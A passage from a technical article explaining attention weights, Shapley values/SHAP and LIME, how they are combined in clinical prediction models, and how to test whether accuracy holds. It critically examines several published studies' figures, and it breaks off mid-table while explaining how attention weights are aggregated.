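# Combining attention with SHAP and LIME: accuracy, transparency and misleading explanations

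## What attention, SHAP and LIME are, and how they are combined

Attention, SHAP and LIME each produce scores that people use to explain a machine learning model's predictions. Attention is part of the model. For each input, it computes weights that determine how much each piece of the input counts in an average. An analyst runs SHAP or LIME on a finished model, feeding it altered versions of an input and recording how the output changes. Developers often publish attention weights together with SHAP or LIME scores.

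In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) trained several neural networks to predict sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, up to six hours before its recorded onset. They used a public dataset of hourly records from 40,336 intensive care patients. For the strongest network, they used both attention and SHAP to show which measurements mattered. Heart rate had the highest attention score, followed by mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. SHAP also ranked those four high, but it gave more importance than attention did to glucose and white blood cell count. The study used only past records, and no nurse or doctor saw the charts. A nurse using such a system would see an alert with an attention map and a SHAP chart side by side. If both point to lactate,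 the nurse may take that as confirmation. If glucose ranks high in the SHAP chart but low in the attention map, the nurse needs to know what each display measures.

The demand for such displays comes from a trade-off that Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) describe in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Decision trees, rule lists and linear models are easy to read but tend to be less accurate on complex tasks, while deep neural networks are more accurate but hard to read. SHAP and LIME seem to offer a way around this choice because they are post-hoc explainers, which explain a trained model's predictions without changing the model. In their general forms they are also model-agnostic, needing only the model's inputs and outputs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) distinguish them from attention in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*. SHAP and LIME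 measure importance by changing the data after training, whereas an attention model learns its weighting of the variables during training.

### Attention

A model with attention first turns each element of its input into a vector (a list of numbers). An element may be a word, a patch of an image or a few hours of a patient's record. The model then multiplies each vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value. It uses the queries and keys to match elements with each other, and passes on the content held in the values.

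To update element *i*, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every element *j*, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The output $o_i$ is an average of the values, weighted by the attention weights $a_{ij}$. If the scaled scores for three elements are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) wrote the same operation for all elements at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$. They divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and training slows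 down.

A model usually performs this operation many times. Each layer runs several copies in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and then processes their output further. The next layer takes that result as its input, so from the second layer on, a vector that began as one word already contains a mixture of other words. In the network Vaswani and colleagues built, the encoder, which is the half that reads the input, has six layers of eight heads and so produces 48 tables of attention weights for a single sentence. They mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention could make models more interpretable. Researchers have disputed for years whether a weight measures how important an element is for the prediction, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* calls interpreting weights this way a common confusion in clinical AI.

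To interpret attention weights, a reader has to know which elements they apply to, and published descriptions can be unclear about this. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues divided each patient's 48-hour record into twelve four-hour blocks, each containing all the measurements. Attention in such a network distributes weight over the time blocks. Yet they report one attention score per measurement (0.214 for heart rate, for example) and state that every element corresponds to one clinical variable. The two descriptions do not fit the same model, so heart rate's first place in the attention ranking is weak evidence about what the network used.

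### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory. Several players cooperate and earn a payoff, and the problem is to divide it fairly when each player's contribution depends on who else is taking part. In an explanation the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

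$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The difference at the end is feature $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can arrive.

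Take a model that estimates a patient's risk from two features, A and B. The risk is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20, which add up to the 0.50 rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.60. Alone, A adds 0.20 and B adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them. A reader cannot detect this joint effect from the scores alone, because a model in which A always adds 0.30 and B always adds 0.20 would produce the same scores.

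The case for this way of dividing rests on four axioms, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, name in restating the 1953 result that no other method satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output with all features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features receive the same value.
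- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They used a different set of axioms, relying heavily on consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also claimed that symmetry follows from the other axioms, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and shows that the uniqueness result needs symmetry as a separate axiom. This changes little for users, since Shapley values are symmetric anyway.

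A game can be played without some of its players, but most models cannot run with missing features. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Programs approximate this by filling in the absent features with reference values, usually drawn from background data. The 0.10 in the example is therefore the risk for a reference patient or the average risk over a group of them, and a different group would give different scores.

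The other difficulty is cost. Forty variables, the number in the sepsis data, form about 1.1 trillion subsets. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version that Lundberg and Lee proposed, relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a regression problem. One looks for the additive function $g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$ that comes closest to $f(S)$ in weighted squared error, under the condition that it matches $f$ exactly when no feature is present and when all are. Each other subset has the weight

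$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With four features, a subset of one or three features has weight 0.25 and a subset of two has weight 0.125, so the nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. In the two-feature example, the condition fixes $\phi_0$ at 0.10 and the sum of the two scores at 0.50. Scores of 0.20 and 0.10 would match the single-feature outputs, but their sum is 0.20 too low. Least squares adds half the shortfall to each score, which again gives 0.30 and 0.20.

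KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of subsets instead of all of them. Its answer approaches the true Shapley values as the sample grows toward the full set, but Fumagalli and colleagues note that practical samples are often orders of magnitude smaller, so the sampling method matters. A popular method is to pair every subset with its complement. They prove that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences in $f$ between the two. In the example, A's value is half the sum of $f(AB) - f(\emptyset) = 0.50$ and $f(A) - f(B) = 0.10$, which is 0.30. Their estimator, OddSHAP, builds on this result. With about 100 model evaluations per feature, it had the best average rank over eight tasks. On the largest task, with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved variant of KernelSHAP. The bars in a SHAP chart made by sampling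 are estimates, even if the chart shows no margin of error.

### LIME

LIME is a year older than SHAP and begins from a simpler thought. A complex model may follow no readable rule overall, but close to one particular input a straight line may describe it well enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, find that line in three steps:

1. Perturb the input many times, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and record the model's output for each altered version.
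2. Weight each altered version by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
3. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs with those weights, limited to a small number of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In the two-feature example, suppose the full input has weight 1, each version with one feature removed has weight 0.5, and the version with both removed has weight 0.25. The weighted fit then gives A about 0.33 and B about 0.23. These sum to about 0.57, more than the 0.50 rise in risk, because LIME does not require its scores to add up to that rise.

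Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the use of such scores with a doctor who receives a prediction of flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge. In one of their experiments, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of held-out examples. Its accuracy did not reveal that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", but LIME's explanations did. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

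If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input LIME is explaining, no linear approximation will describe it accurately. The choice of what to perturb also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where removing patches one by one cannot show that the tone was the reason.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

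Any of these scores can be good or bad in several unrelated ways. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against treating the two as one. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

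Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing faithfulness by asking people, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

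The same caution applies to the sepsis study. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues point out that the top-ranked measurements are recognised signs of sepsis, which they take to suggest that the network relies at least partly on real physiology. The match with medical knowledge makes the explanation plausible, but a poor explainer could produce an equally sensible-looking chart for a network that relied on something else, such as how often staff ordered a blood test.

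Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxy measures of faithfulness, such as removing the top-ranked features to see how far the output falls (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those features (sufficiency). The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses something by simplifying, and that an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

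Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. LIME and KernelSHAP both draw random samples, so two runs on the same patient can produce different rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's stability by repeating the run on one input and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of results, where 1 means identical rankings. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each explainer 50 times per input and treats each feature's score as a distribution. The sepsis study's rank correlation of 0.91 for the ten leading SHAP features compares different splits of the training data, so it does not measure whether a second run for the same patient would give the nurse the same chart.

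A stable explanation may still be wrong. An explainer that returned the same list of vital signs for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless. A good fit does not guarantee stability either, so an analyst who checks only the fit can miss changes in the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,400 LIME explanations of random forests. The scores changed when numerical features were cut into bins differently, but the fit of LIME's linear model stayed almost constant.

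### Three ways of combining them

In a side-by-side hybrid, such as the sepsis model, developers train a model with attention, extract the weights, run SHAP or LIME afterwards and present both results together. This is the usual form in applied papers, although the evidence comes from reviews and not from a count. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review of one clinical field, describes attention heatmaps for tissue images and SHAP for tables of clinical or genetic data, as separate tools. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 on attention models, mostly ones that combine several types of data. They found that attention was the most common source of explanations. They also found that attempts to adapt model-agnostic methods were few and often needed a lot of computation,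 and that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic.

Attention can also be part of the explainer's own calculation, an approach that Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) call underexplored in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They keep the Shapley formula but compute the value of each subset of the input from gradient-weighted attention, instead of running the model on many subsets. To get gradient-weighted attention, they take the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, set negative gradients to zero, multiply each gradient by its weight, and average the results over heads and layers. In the first of their three versions, the value of a subset is the sum of these averages from the classification token (an extra element whose final vector the model uses for its prediction) to the words in the subset.

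This saves a great deal of computation, but the resulting scores are faithful to the substitute game, and to the model only as far as the game resembles it. The Shapley formula is also unnecessary in that first version, because the value of a subset is the sum of its words' gradient-weighted attention. Each word adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value equals its own gradient-weighted attention.

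The remaining form is explanation-guided training, which uses attribution scores in the training loss, to select features or to combine several models. Suppose SHAP shows that a hospital model relies on the patient's ID number, a kind of data leak that Ribeiro and colleagues mention. The developer could retrain the model with a penalty in the loss that grows with the ID number's attribution score. The developer would then be using SHAP both to train the model and, later, to explain it.

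Papers that present these hybrids commonly claim that the model keeps its accuracy and that the user learns what the prediction depended on. Running SHAP or LIME after training cannot lower accuracy, since neither changes the model, so for a side-by-side hybrid the first claim depends on whether the network with attention predicts as well as a comparable one without it. Explanation-guided training changes the predictions, so the developer has to compare accuracy before and after. The second claim holds for the nurse with the sepsis alert only if the map and the chart are faithful to the network and the nurse draws the right conclusion from them.

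## Building the model and checking that accuracy holds

SHAP and LIME cannot change the accuracy of a side-by-side hybrid, so only the effect of its attention layers needs checking. A developer has to compare the network's accuracy with and without those layers, and show that the full network is no less accurate than the best model of any other kind.

Published comparisons sometimes treat an explainer as a separate model. *Unlocking Biomedical Insights* (Nair, Babu and colleagues, 2025) presents HAIN, an attention network that identifies cancer types from the activity of thousands of genes. The paper compares HAIN with a plain deep network, which reached 91.7% accuracy, and with "LIME + DNN", the plain network with LIME explanations, which reached 91.1%. These two figures should be identical because LIME makes no predictions of its own. If Nair and colleagues trained the plain network twice,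 the 0.6 percentage point gap gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between training runs.

Researchers hoped to build networks that were both accurate and readable before Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer, an attention-based design, in 2017. An early example is RETAIN, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues published in 2016 and called "an interpretable predictive model for healthcare". It used attention to weigh a patient's past visits, starting from the most recent. Jimeng Sun, who worked on RETAIN, also worked on *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether attention reduces accuracy on hospital records.

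### Where attention goes in the network

Developers can add an attention layer to an existing network or build the whole network around attention, as in a Transformer. Adding a layer gives a cleaner comparison because the rest of the network stays the same. Fan and colleagues tried both approaches. They built StageAttn by adding one multi-head attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent network that processes a record step by step and carries a memory forward. They also trained a Transformer.

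The sepsis network of Taparugssanagorn and colleagues is a mixture of designs, and its construction shows how many choices come before any explanation:

1. They fill each gap in a patient's record with the last known value, or with the median of the training data if there is no earlier value.
2. They scale every measurement to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and cut the records into 48-hour windows that overlap by half.
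3. A convolutional layer slides small filters along the hours to pick up short trends.
4. The network turns each of the twelve four-hour blocks into a vector of 64 numbers, adds a learned code for the block's position, and puts a classification token at the front.
5. Two Transformer blocks, each with four attention heads, process this sequence. A final layer turns the classification token's vector into a probability of sepsis within six hours.

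The resulting model, CNN-ViT, is named after the convolutional neural network and the Vision Transformer. A developer who wants one attention weight per measurement rather than per block of time has to make each measurement a separate element before training. This produces a different network, so its accuracy has to be checked separately.

### A fair test

A convincing comparison has several parts:

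- **Splits.** All records of one patient go into the same part of the data: training, validation or test. Anything that learns from data, including scaling, gap filling and feature selection, uses the training part only. Otherwise information about the test cases leaks into the model, and the test score comes out too high.
- **Versions.** The developer trains the network with and without attention on the same splits and spends equal effort on tuning both. It helps to train another version that keeps the attention layer but gives every element the same weight. This version has almost as many parameters, so it shows whether a gain comes from the learned weights or merely from a larger network. If equal weights predict just as well, the learned weights were not needed for the accuracy, which is a reason to be careful about reading much into them.
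- **Seeds.** A random seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Each version needs several seeds, since two runs of the same network can differ by as much as two designs.
- **Outside baselines.** The comparison includes strong models of a different kind.
- **Margin.** Before looking at the results, the developer decides how large a loss would still be acceptable.

Suppose a developer trains both versions with five seeds, and the version with attention scores higher by 0.004, −0.002, 0.006, 0.001 and 0.001. For $S$ seeds with mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, a 95% confidence interval is

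$$\bar d \pm t_{S-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{S}}$$

where $t_{S-1}$ is a constant from the t-distribution, 2.78 for five seeds. The mean here is 0.002 and the interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.006. The interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show that attention helps. Nor does it prove that the two versions are equally good. If the developer had decided that a loss of 0.005 was acceptable, the claim that accuracy holds would pass, because the whole interval lies above −0.005. With a margin of 0.001 it would fail.

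This interval covers only the randomness of training. To account for the limited number of test patients, the developer can draw patients from the test set at random with replacement, score both versions on them, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences in score forms a second interval.

The choice of score matters when the outcome is rare. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. The F1 score combines them:

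$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts true positives, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed cases. All of these depend on the threshold at which a probability becomes an alarm. Two other scores cover every threshold at once. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is roughly equal to the share of positive cases if the model ranks patients at random. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

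### Which baselines count as strong

On tabular data, neural networks are usually compared with boosted-tree models such as XGBoost or LightGBM, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In 2026 the comparison also needs to include tabular foundation models, which are Transformers pretrained once on many simulated datasets. Given a set of labelled examples and a new case, these models predict the answer for that case without further training.

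According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026), the recent model TabPFN-3.5 outperforms extensively tuned conventional methods on TabArena, a benchmark of varied regression and classification datasets. The result is an aggregate, so boosted trees may still do better on a particular dataset, and it makes sense to run both. Neither kind of model is built for a 48-hour record, so the analyst would first have to summarise each measurement in a few columns, such as its latest value, extremes and trend. If a network with attention over time cannot outperform a good model on those columns, its more complicated design has not improved accuracy.

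Developers working with clinical data often weight errors on the rare class more heavily during training, but TabPFN-3.5 does not accept such weights. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned it for about half an hour on one graphics processor to produce WeightedPFN, which accepts them. An analyst can also leave the model unchanged and use validation data to choose the alarm threshold.

The strongest tabular baseline is thus itself an attention model, but its weights would not produce the chart a nurse expects. In the simplified one-layer version that Xia and colleagues use to explain the idea, each weight applies to a whole labelled example, so the nurse would see which past patients counted toward the prediction but not whether lactate did.

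### Adding attention to a hospital model

Fan and colleagues trained StageNet, StageAttn and the Transformer on three tasks using MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The models predicted death from the records of 137,778 patients, length of stay from 220,853 samples, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, from 179,945 samples. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results with the time intervals between them.

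| Task and score | StageNet | StageAttn | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, PR-AUC | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.613 |
| Mortality, ROC-AUC | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Mortality, F1 | 0.619 | 0.610 | 0.527 |
| Ketoacidosis, PR-AUC | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| Ketoacidosis, ROC-AUC | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| Ketoacidosis, F1 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.094 |
| Length of stay, accuracy | 0.586 | 0.582 | 0.243 |

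They conclude that adding attention layers to recurrent models "does not harm predictive performance". Most of the StageNet and StageAttn figures are close enough to make this believable, but the F1 score for ketoacidosis fell by two thirds when they added attention.

Estimated case counts help explain that drop. Fan and colleagues do not give the size of their test set, but if it was a tenth of the samples, the published accuracy and F1 scores fit whole numbers of cases. StageNet would have found 9 true cases and made 89 errors in total, StageAttn would have found 2 and made 66, and the Transformer would have found 3 and made 58. The F1 formula then gives StageAttn 4/(4 + 66) = 0.057. On these counts, StageNet made 37 more positive predictions than StageAttn, 7 of them correct and 30 wrong.

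PR-AUC was practically the same for the two networks. StageAttn probably ranked the patients about as well but gave them lower probabilities, so fewer of them crossed the alarm threshold. A threshold chosen on validation data might close most of the gap, but a hospital that installed StageAttn with the threshold unchanged would lose seven of the nine correct alarms.

The test set also contains few cases of ketoacidosis, which limits what we can learn from this task. The Transformer's 58 errors include all the cases it missed, so there were at most 61 true cases among some 18,000 samples. A program that never predicted ketoacidosis would make no more than 61 errors, fewer than StageNet or StageAttn. With so few cases, the standard error of a ROC-AUC near 0.85 is about 0.03, twice the difference between the two networks. The Transformer's lead in PR-AUC on ketoacidosis is equally uncertain.

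ROC-AUC fell slightly on mortality too, by 0.014, while PR-AUC rose by 0.009. Fan and colleagues report one score for each model and task, without repeated seeds or confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether adding attention caused a small loss or none. They found no large loss in ranking after adding one attention layer to a network that already worked. This matters because gradient-weighted attention, which requires a network with attention, gave the most faithful explanations in their tests.

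The Transformer, which replaces the recurrent network entirely, got fewer than half as many lengths of stay right as the other two models and did worse at predicting mortality. Fan and colleagues think it trained poorly on length of stay, which seems right given the size of the gap. A better-tuned Transformer might have done well, so the result is weak evidence against Transformers in general, but it does show that developers who switch to an attention-based design cannot assume accuracy will hold. The study also did not test boosted trees or a tabular foundation model, which may outperform StageNet on the same records.

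### The sepsis benchmark

Taparugssanagorn and colleagues compared more designs and reported intervals. They trained nine networks on the same data and tested a weighted ensemble, which averages the networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks with higher F1 scores on validation data. The table shows seven of these ten models. LSTM is a common recurrent network, and TCN is a convolutional network that covers long stretches of time.

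| Model | Uses attention | F1 | PR-AUC | p-value against CNN-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-ViT | yes | 0.454 | 0.480 | – |
| Weighted ensemble | in part | 0.453 | 0.475 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | yes | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.18 |
| TCN | no | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.11 |
| CNN-LSTM | no | 0.449 | 0.460 | 0.09 |
| LSTM | no | 0.445 | 0.460 | 0.08 |
| 1D-CNN | no | 0.422 | 0.430 | below 0.05 |

CNN-ViT ranked first, but its lead is too small to mean much. The 95% interval for its F1 score runs from 0.435 to 0.475, and the ensemble's runs from 0.430 to 0.475. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues describe the leading models' performance as broadly comparable. The TCN is the most informative comparison for judging whether attention reduces accuracy, because it has no attention and its F1 score was only 0.003 lower than CNN-ViT's. Attention therefore had no clear effect on accuracy on this dataset.

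An ablation, in which the researchers remove one part of a network and test it again, supports the same conclusion. Without its Transformer blocks, CNN-ViT's F1 score fell from 0.454 to 0.442. That is still inside the interval for the full network, and the ablation results have no intervals of their own. Removing the blocks also makes the network smaller. The CNN-LSTM, which has a recurrent layer in place of the Transformer blocks, reached 0.449. Attention in particular may therefore account for less than half of the 0.012 drop, with the rest due to having no layer that connects the hours.

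The abstract leads with CNN-ViT's accuracy of 88.25%, which sounds better than it is. From the F1 score of 0.454 and the recall $R$ of 0.748 one can work out the precision $P$:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.454 \times 0.748}{1.496 - 0.454} \approx 0.33$$

So about two alarms in three are false. The share of positive windows, $\pi$, then follows from the error rate, which consists of missed cases and false alarms:

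$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

The left side is 0.1175 and the bracket is about 1.80, so $\pi$ is about 6.5%. Among 1,000 windows, 65 would precede sepsis. The network would catch 49 of them, miss 16 and raise about 101 false alarms, making 117 errors in total. A program that always answered "no sepsis" would make 65 errors and have an accuracy of about 93.5%, higher than any network in the study.

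Unlike the program that always answers "no", CNN-ViT detects some sepsis cases, and its PR-AUC of 0.48 is about seven times what random ranking would achieve with 6.5% positives. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues also recommend using recall, F1 and PR-AUC instead of accuracy. But the 6.5% figure conflicts with their statement that about 15% of the data were sepsis cases. With 15% positives, the same recall and precision would give an accuracy of about 73%. The share also matters for training, because they weight each class in inverse proportion to its size. A sepsis case gets a weight of 3.33 at a 15% share, but 7.7 at 6.5%. Either the test data had a different mix from the training data or one of the published figures is wrong.

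The choice of windows and splits also weakens the accuracy evidence. Neighbouring 48-hour windows from the same patient share 24 hours of data. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues describe splits that preserve the proportion of sepsis cases, but they do not mention keeping each patient's windows in the same set. If some patients had windows in both the training and test sets, every score would be too high, and more flexible networks might gain the most.

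They also held out whole intensive care units to imitate a move to a new ward. They write that recall and F1 fall modestly for all models under this test, but in their table, CNN-ViT and the ensemble each have exactly the same recall, F1 score and PR-AUC as in the main test. A separate test on different patients is unlikely to reproduce all three scores exactly for two models, and the table's caption calls the results "estimated", so it is safer not to count them as a second confirmation.

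The benchmark includes neither boosted trees nor a tabular foundation model, so the study compares neural networks only with each other. This is a serious gap because the data is a table of hourly measurements.

### Papers that report very high accuracy

Some hybrids have much more striking accuracy figures. Rhagini and Thilagamani (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI with Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Prediction*, describe HEAM, which combines attention with SHAP and with Grad-CAM, a method that turns gradients into a heatmap. They report 99.5% accuracy in the abstract and 99.6% in the results. Sahu, Kumar and colleagues, in *Explainable Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with Multimodal Inputs for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, report 99.34% accuracy in grading eye damage from diabetes. Nair and colleagues report a lower figure for HAIN, 94.3%, but their task has 33 classes.

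| Model | Samples | Reported accuracy | Nearest version without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAM | 569 | 99.5% or 99.6% | 98.5% |
| HAIN | 10,335 | 94.3% | 91.7% |
| Retinopathy model | 88,705 | 99.34% | 98.80% |

**Size of the test set.** HEAM uses the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 samples. Rhagini and Thilagamani kept 20% for testing, or about 114 samples. One error in 114 gives an accuracy of 99.1% and no errors gives 100%, so neither 99.5% nor 99.6% is possible on that test set. Averaging over several runs could produce such figures, but Rhagini and Thilagamani describe a single split.

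Even if the model did classify 113 of 114 patients correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 95% to almost 100%. That range includes the accuracy of every conventional model in the comparison, from k-nearest neighbours at 95.7% to a random forest at 98.1%. The 1.1-point gap between the network with HEAM and the same network without it is a difference of about one patient.

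The retinopathy study has a much larger main dataset, but one of its other two test sets has the same problem. Sahu and colleagues also used Messidor, a collection of 1,200 eye photographs, and kept 20% (240 images) for testing, so each image changes accuracy by 0.42 percentage points. They report 98.20% for one version, which falls between the scores for 235 correct images (97.92%) and 236 (98.33%).

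The reported scores contain other inconsistencies. An F1 score always lies between precision and recall, but Rhagini and Thilagamani list a precision of 98.6%, a recall of 98.9% and an F1 score of 99.1% for the plain network. Sahu and colleagues have a row with a precision of 97.2%, a recall of 97.6% and an F1 score of 96.9%. HEAM's ROC-AUC is 0.998 in a table and 0.97 in a figure. These errors may be slips in preparing the tables, but they mean readers can't trust differences of half a point.

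Before training, Rhagini and Thilagamani transform the features with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the diagnoses to find the combination of features that best separates the classes. They do not mention fitting it only on the training data. If they fitted it on all 569 samples, information about the test diagnoses leaked into the network's training. With two classes, the method also reduces the 30 features to a single number, which is inconsistent with using a network that slides filters along a list of features and a SHAP chart that ranks those features.

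The retinopathy study has a more basic problem, because its three image collections contain almost no clinical data. Sahu and colleagues therefore simulated the patients' blood sugar, body mass index, blood pressure and other variables from published statistics. They describe precautions against leakage and a review by clinical experts, but not whether they drew different values for each grade of eye damage. If they did, they gave the model information about the correct grade, in the test data as well. Otherwise, the simulated values carry no information about the patient and cannot improve the predictions. Sahu and colleagues then run SHAP on these values and treat the high rank of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as a reason for clinicians to trust the model.

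The 99.34% accuracy is also hard to believe for EyePACS. By their own description, about a quarter of the images in that dataset are too poor to grade, and a single person labelled each image. A model that matched more than 99% of those labels, across five grades of disease, would be reproducing judgments that a second expert would probably often dispute.

In an ablation for their retinopathy study, Sahu and colleagues combine image and clinical features either with attention weights or by simply concatenating them. Attention does better in all nine pairings of dataset and classifier, by 0.40 to 0.54 points. They give no seeds or confidence intervals, and such an even gain is surprising on test sets that range from 240 images to many thousands.

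HAIN has no such comparison. It differs from the plain network in its attention layers, gene selection method, training loss and use of prototypes (typical cases that stand for a group), so nobody can tell which of these produced the extra 2.6 points. At least one component, a penalty in the loss meant to make the network use few genes, cannot have contributed. Nair and colleagues define it as the sum of the absolute attention weights, but those weights come from a softmax, so the penalty is always one and has no effect on training.

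In HEAM, the attention layer comes after a fully connected layer of 128 units, each of which mixes information from the whole input. The attention weights apply to these units, so a doctor would not get a weight for cell radius or texture even if accuracy really improved. HEAM also feeds SHAP values back into attention during training, so it is explanation-guided training rather than a simple side-by-side hybrid.

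Nair and colleagues report 89.6% for XGBoost and 87.2% for a random forest, both below the plain network, but they don't describe the tuning or the test split. Rhagini and Thilagamani tuned their conventional models by grid search, which is better practice, and their random forest came within two patients of HEAM. Their dataset is so easy that almost any sensible method scores above 95%, so we can learn little about attention from a high score.

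A model's reported performance can depend heavily on the data. *Interpretable and robust intrusion detection* (2026) describes a small convolutional network with attention, explained with SHAP and LIME. The model detected 99% of attacks in a 2017 network security benchmark but 85% in a 2023 benchmark that covers internet-connected devices. If the paper had used only the older benchmark, it would have reported 99%, as papers on other hybrids do.

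## Extracting an explanation from attention weights

A network with attention computes far more weights than a chart can show. The sepsis network CNN-ViT has eight heads, and each produces a 13-by-13 table of weights for the twelve time blocks and the classification token. That makes 1,352 attention weights for a single 48-hour window, whereas a chart over time needs only twelve numbers, one per block. Developers have to choose which weights to use and how to combine them, so two developers can draw different charts of the same prediction.

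In head $h$ of layer $l$, element $i$ attends to element $j$ with weight $a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$. Most methods use the row of weights for the classification token, $c$.

### Mean and maximum over heads

The simplest approach takes one layer, usually the last, and combines its $H$ heads by their mean or their maximum:

$$\text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} a^{(h)}_{cj}, \qquad \text{max}_j = \max_h a^{(h)}_{cj}$$

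Suppose a network treats each measurement as a separate element and has two heads:

| Measurement | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
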